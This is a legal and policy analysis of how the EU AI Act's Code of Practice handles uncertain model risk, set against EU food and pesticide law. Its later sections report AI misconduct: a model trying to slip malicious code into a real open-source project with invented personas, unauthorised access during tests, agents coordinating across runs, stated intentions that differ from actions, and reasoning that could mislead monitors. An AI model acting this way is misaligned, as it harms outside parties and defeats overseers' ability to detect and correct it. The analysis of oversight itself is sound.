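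All these laws set the burden of proof themselves rather than leaving it to the precautionary principle alone. When the EU withdrew virginiamycin from animal feed, the authorities had to supply evidence of the risk. A lawyer therefore could not apply the *Waddenzee* standard to AI models just because the Code mentions precaution. Under that standard, authorities may approve a project only once they are certain it will do no harm, and the AI Act has no equivalent rule.

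### A report instead of an approval

A signatory can release a model without the approval of any public authority. It must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

A company can submit the report up to 15 business days late, but only if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the company's justification for accepting the risks but need not include the test results. The Office may therefore learn why a company thinks its model is safe up to three weeks before it can check the evidence, while people are already using the model.

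The Office sees the company's general approach slightly earlier, since it should receive the Framework about a week before release. In that time it could notice that a risk tier is missing, but it probably couldn't establish whether the tiers are set at the right levels.

Prior approval would be most useful for models whose parameters anyone can download. A company can switch off a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies that thousands of people have downloaded. An order to withdraw a downloadable model would therefore come too late to prevent much of the harm.

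The main argument against requiring approval is that it would be slow. If the Office took 12 months, as a member state may for a pesticide product, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold over that period, at METR's latest estimate of the doubling time. The model would be far behind newer ones by the time anyone could use it. The Office could also become a bottleneck because its evaluation unit is small. A shorter waiting period for models that reach a new risk tier would reduce this problem, but lawmakers would have to add it to the Act to bind every provider.

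### Lighter rules for models like an older one

A company has less to prove if its new model closely resembles one that the Code already treats as safe, which Appendix 2 calls a "safe reference model". The older model can qualify if it went through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office received a Model Report on it. It can also qualify if a company put it on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025. In either case, the signatory must know enough about the older model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

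The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, may point to a material increase in risk.

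These conditions partly reverse the burden of proof. Measure 4.2 requires the company to have a reason to think that the risks are acceptable, but under Appendix 2 it is often enough to have no reason to think that they are unacceptable. Unknown differences between two models do not count against the new one, although they are a large part of the problem when evidence is scarce. The company must allow for missing information and measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which restores some of the lost caution, but the Code also lets the company decide how wide that margin should be.

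A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators before release, and the company does not have to give independent researchers free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for all its systemic risks, the company also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The company still has to explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

There is a good case for this exemption. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested thoroughly would learn little from repeating every test. Without an exemption, its best evaluators might spend weeks on that version instead of examining a more capable model.

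The exemption for models released before the Code is harder to defend, because some of them never went through the process that the Code requires. In *Waddenzee*, fishermen had been collecting cockles by machine for many years, but the court still treated each annual licence as a new project whose effects the authority had to consider. A model's time on the market is some evidence of safety, but a short record without a catastrophe, like the one since ChatGPT's release, cannot rule out a substantial risk.

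Small increases could also add up. The wording seems to allow a model that qualified by resemblance to become the reference for the next one, if it has completed the remaining steps. Suppose each new model scores 2 points more than the last on a test of hacking skills, and the company reasonably considers each increase minor. After five releases, the newest model would score 10 points more than the last one outsiders had tested. The company could avoid this by comparing every new model with the original one, but Appendix 2 does not explicitly require that.

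If a reference model loses its status, the company has up to six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped for the newer model. The newer model can keep its exemptions during that time, even though the reason for them no longer applies.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even with perfect evidence, people could disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths, and that its use in medicine will save 50 lives a year. The expected loss is 10 deaths a year, so someone who compares averages would release the model. Someone else might reasonably refuse, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and because the people who die may not be the ones who benefit.

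In *Pfizer*, the court left decisions about the acceptable level of risk to politically accountable institutions. Under the Code, the company defines the risk tiers, decides how to use them and applies them to its own model. It must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but it does not have to give them a say.

A company's view of acceptable risk is likely to differ from the public's because it receives much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe. If an attack caused €1 trillion of damage and the company could pay no more than €100 billion, other people would bear at least nine-tenths of the loss. The company therefore has a financial incentive to accept more risk than the public would, even though its staff may care greatly about those people and a disaster could ruin its reputation.

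No single company sees the total risk. If ten companies each accept an independent 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 100. Each company could meet its own limit while the total exceeded what a government would allow. Only an authority that oversees all of them can set a limit for the total.

There are also practical reasons to let companies write the criteria. They know their models best, and useful risk tiers depend on test details that change with almost every release. Companies also differ in who can use their models and for what. A public authority could still set the overall limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths, and leave companies to translate it into test scores. The AI Act contains no such limit. Teichmann finds that the Act's rules for high-risk systems also set no numerical limits for harms such as bias or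 loss of privacy. Developers, standards bodies and regulators have to settle over time how much of these harms is acceptable.

### Is it lawful to leave this choice to companies?

Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that EU law does not allow the legislature to delegate such decisions. He applies the argument to the AI Act and to the Digital Services Act, under which large online platforms assess and reduce their own systemic risks.

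The argument starts from *Meroni* (9/56), a 1958 case about powers that the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had given to private bodies. The Court of Justice allowed the delegation of limited powers that judges can review against objective criteria, but not of wide discretion to balance competing aims, because that would transfer real political responsibility. Article 290 TFEU similarly lets the legislature empower the Commission to supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law, and the court has treated political choices between conflicting interests as essential. In 2012 it annulled rules on the powers of border guards at sea (C-355/10), partly because they involved such choices and partly because they allowed interference with fundamental rights so serious that the legislature had to be involved.

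Palumbo believes that managing systemic risk requires the same kind of choice. The AI Act protects public health, public security and "society as a whole" without defining adequate protection. People disagree about such aims for political reasons, so a judge has few objective criteria for reviewing a company's decision. The company's safeguards may also restrict other people's rights. Palumbo compares some language models to search engines because both influence what information people can find. A company that blocks certain answers to reduce the risk of manipulation is also deciding how far to limit access to information.

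Palumbo argues that the law leaves the acceptable level of risk open, even though the legislature required companies to reduce these risks. Whoever judges the seriousness of a risk also decides whether it justifies a restriction, and words such as "proportionate" can support several answers.

Palumbo's argument is strongest for harmful manipulation, where people disagree about what counts as harm. It is weaker for biological weapons, because almost everyone wants to prevent a mass-casualty attack. But people can still disagree about how small the probability of an attack must be, or how much useful biology a model should refuse to discuss to reduce it. Palumbo finds the problem clearer under the Digital Services Act, because platforms directly control what their users can publish.

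It is also uncertain whether *Meroni* applies. Palumbo acknowledges that the court has never ruled on political discretion in this type of risk regulation. The AI Act imposes a duty on companies, whereas *Meroni* concerned official powers that a public body had delegated. Many manufacturers of ordinary products also have to judge whether those products are safe enough to sell, and a court might well see an AI company's assessment in the same way.

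Winning such a case might not help the public much. If the court struck down the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, companies would still decide how much risk to accept, but with less supervision. Palumbo wants to keep systemic risk management but have the legislature make more of the political decisions, which would require a more specific law.

The Code already narrows some of the discretion that concerns Palumbo. In a later article, *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) finds nothing in the two laws to show that companies must mitigate every risk they identify. He concludes that they can choose which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. A signatory to the Code has less freedom because Measure 4.2 lets it proceed only if it finds each identified risk acceptable, though it still decides what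 counts as acceptable.

#### Carey's objection to delegated definitions

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the companies creating the risks help define their own obligations. The AI Act's compute threshold does not show what harm a model could do, and the Act leaves most of the detail to the Code, technical standards and the companies' own assessments. Model providers also took part in drafting the Code. Carey expects the companies to favour risks that engineers can measure and to neglect harms to society or fundamental rights.

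Carey wrote about the drafts, and only some of his concerns hold for the final Code. The requirement for measurable risk tiers does favour risks that engineers can test, and discrimination is not among the specified risks. But harmful manipulation is one of them, even though it is hard to measure. The independent experts who wrote the Code chose the four risks that every signatory must assess, but they let the companies decide how much of each risk is acceptable, which is the more consequential decision.

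### What the Commission can do about a bad decision

Supporters of the Act can reply that companies do not have the final say. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model and require changes to it. The Commission can also recall models under these powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider must keep and any further information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

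Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It may hold talks with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

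These powers let the Commission reject a company's view of acceptable risk. If a Framework set the top tier for biological weapons at a level that only a professional laboratory could reach, the Office could ask for the reasoning, run its own tests on the model and demand stronger safeguards.

The company has to justify releasing a model, but once the model is on the market, the Commission has to gather enough evidence to justify intervening, and the company can challenge its decision in court. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission would need more than conjecture, so an inconclusive test that should have kept the model off the market under Measure 4.2 may be too weak to remove it later. The Commission's best argument might be that the company never had an adequate justification for the release, because this requires evidence about the company's reasoning rather than about how dangerous the model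 is.

The only reported use of these powers so far is the formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to providers on 24 August 2026. Such requests can reveal weak reasoning, but they do not establish how much risk the Commission will tolerate. Providers would learn more from a decision requiring one of them to change its tiers or withdraw a model.

Palumbo would still not be fully satisfied, because the Commission is not part of the legislature either. He argues that supervision gives the Commission political discretion alongside the companies. *Pfizer* requires less on this point, and a published limit from the Commission would at least come from an institution that the European Parliament can hold to account.

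### Three decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, before the Code was final, Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. It applied the protections anyway because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. The protections included filters for dangerous requests about such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

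OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, a week after the Commission published the Code. The decision concerned ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined "High" capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as "High" anyway and added the corresponding safeguards.

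Both companies counted doubt against their own product and did not wait for proof that it had crossed the threshold. The same rule applies under recital (a) when a company wants to use a less advanced method. The duties in Article 55 did not yet apply, so the decisions show that companies can adopt such a rule without legal pressure.

However, the decisions were less strict than *Waddenzee*, under which reasonable doubt about harm to a protected site normally prevents a project from going ahead. The companies responded to doubt by strengthening safeguards, and still released both products. That can be proportionate if the safeguards work, but the companies also judged whether they worked well enough. A company also gives up much less by releasing a product with filters than by not releasing it, so these cases are only modest evidence of how a company would behave if caution meant giving up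 more.

Anthropic's case also shows why it matters who writes the rules. Eight days before the release, the company changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. There may have been good technical reasons, since stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping most outsiders. But the company narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it. Under the Code, a signatory can still make such a change, but it must record and explain the change in its Framework and send the new version to the AI Office.

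Claude Opus 4 is also old enough to qualify as a reference model under Appendix 2. Anthropic could therefore use it as the safety standard for a similar model, even though the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold. This might be justified if the new model had equally good safeguards, but it means that a model can count as a "safe reference model" even if its abilities are not known to be harmless.

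Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

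Measure 4.2 requires this outcome when a company cannot find the risks acceptable, although the report does not establish that the Code influenced OpenAI. The outcome is good evidence that a company's own standards can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence that those standards are strict enough, because outsiders do not know how badly the model failed or how close earlier models had come to failing.

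The AI Office may not know either. Signatories must give it a Model Report when they place a model on the market, so it may never receive one for a model that doesn't reach the market. The Office would then have detailed reports on the models that companies considered safe enough, but not on the ones they rejected. It would need both to see what level of risk a company accepts in practice, and could use Article 91 to request the missing information. A company can also keep using a shelved model internally, for example to write code or help with research. Measure 4.2 covers that use too, so OpenAI would still have to find the risks acceptable.

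## Revising the decision when new evidence arrives

A company may accept a model's risks, release it and later find that the decision was based on a mistake. Users may get past the safeguards, or the model may do something that no tester saw. The Code therefore requires the company to keep checking its decision while the model is on the market. EU food law also requires authorities to review decisions they make under uncertainty, but those decisions are usually restrictions.

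### How the Code reopens a decision

The company prepares for this before release. Under Measure 7.2(2), its Model Report must describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. In the hospital scenario, the company might write that the justification fails if users get more than one in a hundred dangerous requests past the filter. Anyone with the data could check that condition. A vague condition such as "the model proves more dangerous than expected" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell when it had been met. The interim report must also contain these conditions, so the AI Office learns them early even if the company delays the full report.

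After release, the company monitors the model under Measure 3.5. It can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, search public forums for signs of misuse and analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an older one. Where possible, this access includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before acting. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

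Monitoring can reveal behaviour that is far too rare to appear in sixty test attempts. If one session in a million contained an attack, there would be a 95 per cent chance that 3 million sessions included at least one. But if a company's automated monitor caught only one attack in ten, the company would need to review about 30 million sessions to have the same chance of detecting one.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds: a condition stated in advance has been met, the model or its use has changed materially, a serious incident or near miss has occurred, or new findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The company then has to repeat the full assessment.

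For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send the Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on sale within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every risk. The exemption for unchanged models has a weakness, because researchers can discover abilities that a model had all along. An update would then depend on the general duty to update, and so on the company's own view of whether the discovery matters.

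Under Measure 1.3, the company reviews the Framework on a slower cycle, every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The review must cover any departures from the Framework since the last review and the reasons for them.

### Reporting serious incidents

Some events have to be reported without waiting for an update. Commitment 9 sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

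| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed. This is one of the Code's more precautionary rules. The company sends further reports at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

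The deadlines do not help if the company is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the tests with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Under the Code's rule, the deadline for a case like January's would run from August.

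### Provisional measures in food law

Article 7 of the General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, applies when an assessment finds possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may take provisional measures while scientists gather information for a fuller assessment. The measures must not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires, and the authorities must review them "within a reasonable period of time". That period depends on the risk and on what information is missing, since a contamination test might take weeks but a study of lifelong exposure takes years. The Commission's Communication of 2000 had asked for this kind of review, and Article 7 makes it legally binding for food.

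### The neonicotinoid restrictions

The EU restricted neonicotinoid insecticides under its pesticide regulation rather than Article 7, but the restrictions show how long a review can take and what it can result in. In January 2013 EFSA reported high risks to honeybees from insecticide dust and from residues in pollen and nectar. Gaps in the data prevented it from completing parts of the assessment.

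In May 2013 the Commission banned most uses of the three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, such as maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. Farmers could still use them in greenhouses and on sugar beet, which they harvest before it flowers. The Commission promised to begin reviewing new evidence within two years. It also ordered the producers to submit more data by the end of 2014, including on pollinators other than honeybees.

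In 2015 EFSA invited anyone with relevant data to send it in, and in February 2018 it concluded that most uses posed a risk to honeybees or wild bees. The review led the Commission to tighten its restrictions that May, almost five years after the first ones, by banning all outdoor use, including uses that carried a low risk.

The General Court upheld the 2013 restrictions in *Bayer CropScience* (T-429/13). It held that a producer seeking approval must prove that its substance meets the legal criteria, but that if the Commission reopens the approval before it expires, the Commission must prove that the substance no longer meets them. The Commission can do so by showing that later scientific or regulatory developments have invalidated the original finding. Bayer appealed (C-499/18 P) and lost in May 2021. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may reopen an approval at any time in light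 of new scientific knowledge, and that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required where the precautionary principle applies, because the science is by definition uncertain.

The same approach would suit the AI Act. A Model Report records both the company's original finding and the conditions under which that finding would no longer hold. If one of those conditions were met and the company did nothing, the Commission could cite the company's own report to argue that the finding was no longer valid.

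### A provisional ban and a provisional release

Under Article 7 the restriction is provisional, whereas under the Code the provisional decision is the company's finding that it may sell the model. Bees had some protection on the main flowering crops while EFSA reviewed the neonicotinoids, but people can normally go on using a model while the company reviews its justification for that model.

Measure 7.6 gives the company "a reasonable amount of time" to complete an update and does not suspend sales in the meantime. The AI Office could argue that Measure 4.2 suspends them, because it allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and a determination without a valid justification should not count. The company could answer that its old determination stands until a new one replaces it. Measure 4.2 also requires action when a company can foresee that it will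 soon find the risks unacceptable, which partly settles the question. A company with strong evidence of danger therefore cannot delay action because its review is unfinished, but one with ambiguous evidence probably can.

The contrast with pesticide law is weaker than the contrast with Article 7. Pesticide approvals expire, usually after ten or fifteen years, so permission to sell is provisional there too. The Commission restricted neonicotinoids after they had been on sale for years.

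Whether the restriction or the permission is provisional also affects who has a reason to produce the missing evidence. Article 7 does not assign the task to anyone, but a producer whose product is restricted has a strong reason to fund studies that might get the restriction lifted. An AI company whose model is already on sale gains little commercially from evidence that could force it to withdraw the model. To compensate, the Code requires the company to look for such evidence and to let outsiders look as well. It has no direct equivalent of EFSA's open call, in which a public body collected and assessed the data itself.

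The Code says little about relaxing safeguards when new evidence is reassuring. Measure 7.6's examples all concern changes or bad news, and no measure requires a company to check whether a restriction is still necessary. Two provisions do allow safeguards to be loosened. A company may begin by giving access only to vetted users and expand it gradually "based on post-market monitoring", which comes close to a provisional restriction in the sense of Article 7. A model also no longer needs the Code's security protections once anyone can download a more capable one, because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model.

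A company may also remove a filter on its own initiative, for example because it blocks too many harmless questions about biology. Recital (c), on proportionality, supports this if the risk has proved smaller than the company feared. But removing a filter is a deliberate change to the model, so if the removal materially undermines the existing justification, the company must complete a new full assessment before users get the changed version. This requirement is sensible if wrongly removing a filter would do more harm than keeping an unnecessary one.

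### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

An incident in Britain shows how the triggers might work. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

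UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm.

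Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this test would probably lie between about 11 and 35 per cent. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The test was also unusually hard, and in some runs faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would take such actions elsewhere.

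#### Was the model on the EU market?

It is unclear whether the Code's duties after release applied to Mythos 5 in July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered the model only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. In late June, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) mentioned only American recipients. The EU's cybersecurity agency gained access around September, after negotiations with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Supplying a model to a single paying customer in the EU could be enough to place it on the market, because the AI Act covers any supply for use there in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a public agency access for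 testing probably would not be enough.

Without a release in the EU, there may have been no Model Report on Mythos 5 to update. The incident could still fall under the Code through Fable 5, Anthropic's more widely available model, because Measure 7.6 also covers near misses involving a "similar model". If Fable 5 was on sale in the EU and had materially similar abilities and tendencies, the incident could have reopened the decision on it. The case can illustrate the triggers, but it does not show that Anthropic owed the AI Office an update.

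#### A near miss or a serious incident?

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the event "a serious incident", but the AI Act uses the term only for events that cause actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and AISI found none. The four cases in which Anthropic's models did get into other organisations' systems come closer to the "serious cybersecurity breach" for which the Code sets a deadline, though they would also have to be severe enough.

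The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The attack on the open-source project fits this definition. If the maintainer had accepted the submitted code, it could have reached the project's users. The institute writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The Code's definition of a near miss is not limited to commercially available configurations, and its definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Both definitions count against an objection Anthropic could raise, that the attack was possible only because the testers had turned off the filters. The institute does say that the configuration it tested is not commercially available. But iTnews reports that invited users get Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5, which would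 weaken the objection for those users.

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but not near misses, and a company has to include data on near misses only when it reports a related serious incident. The AI Office might therefore first learn of a near miss from an updated Model Report, weeks or months later.

#### Would it require an update?

Measure 7.6 lists near misses, without further conditions, as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report. Measure 1.3, on the Framework, counts only near misses "likely to indicate" unacceptable risks. Read literally, the incident would therefore require a Model Report update more readily than a new Framework review. A company could reply that a near miss matters under Measure 7.6 only if it undermines the particular justification in the report. The incident would be strong evidence against a justification that depended on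 the model respecting the limits of its task. It would reveal little about one that depended entirely on filters, because the test was run without them.

The institute's follow-up experiments point to a further ground for revising the decision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when they let it continue working, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3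 to 31 per cent.

A company that had judged Mythos 5's tendencies by asking it questions would therefore have got a misleadingly good result. Measure 7.6 covers this, because its examples include developments that materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests. The misleading result is a stronger reason for an update than the attack alone, since it casts doubt on a method the company may have used for other risks too. The experiments do not show how often the model would start such an attack in ordinary use, because each began when the model was already about to submit the malicious code.

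The findings also matter for monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues consider invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such a false excuse. Anthropic had concluded from an earlier incident that its own monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason. A company that relies on such a monitor to discover when the company's own justification fails would also have to reconsider that safeguard.

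The institute and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the institute discovered the attack. If a company waited for results like these before updating its Model Report, the AI Office would have an outdated justification for almost three months. Commitment 9 avoids this problem for serious incidents by requiring a short report first and a full one later, but Measure 7.6 has no such stages. Anthropic revised its public assessment sooner, raising its risk rating in September for the successor model Mythos 5.1.

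Evidence from newer models would be harder to use as a reason to relax safeguards. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack in the institute's reconstruction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the improvement is partly because Opus 5.5 more often recognised that someone might be testing it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as a warning even if the model says that nothing is real, but good behaviour in the same simulation is a much weaker reason to remove a safeguard.
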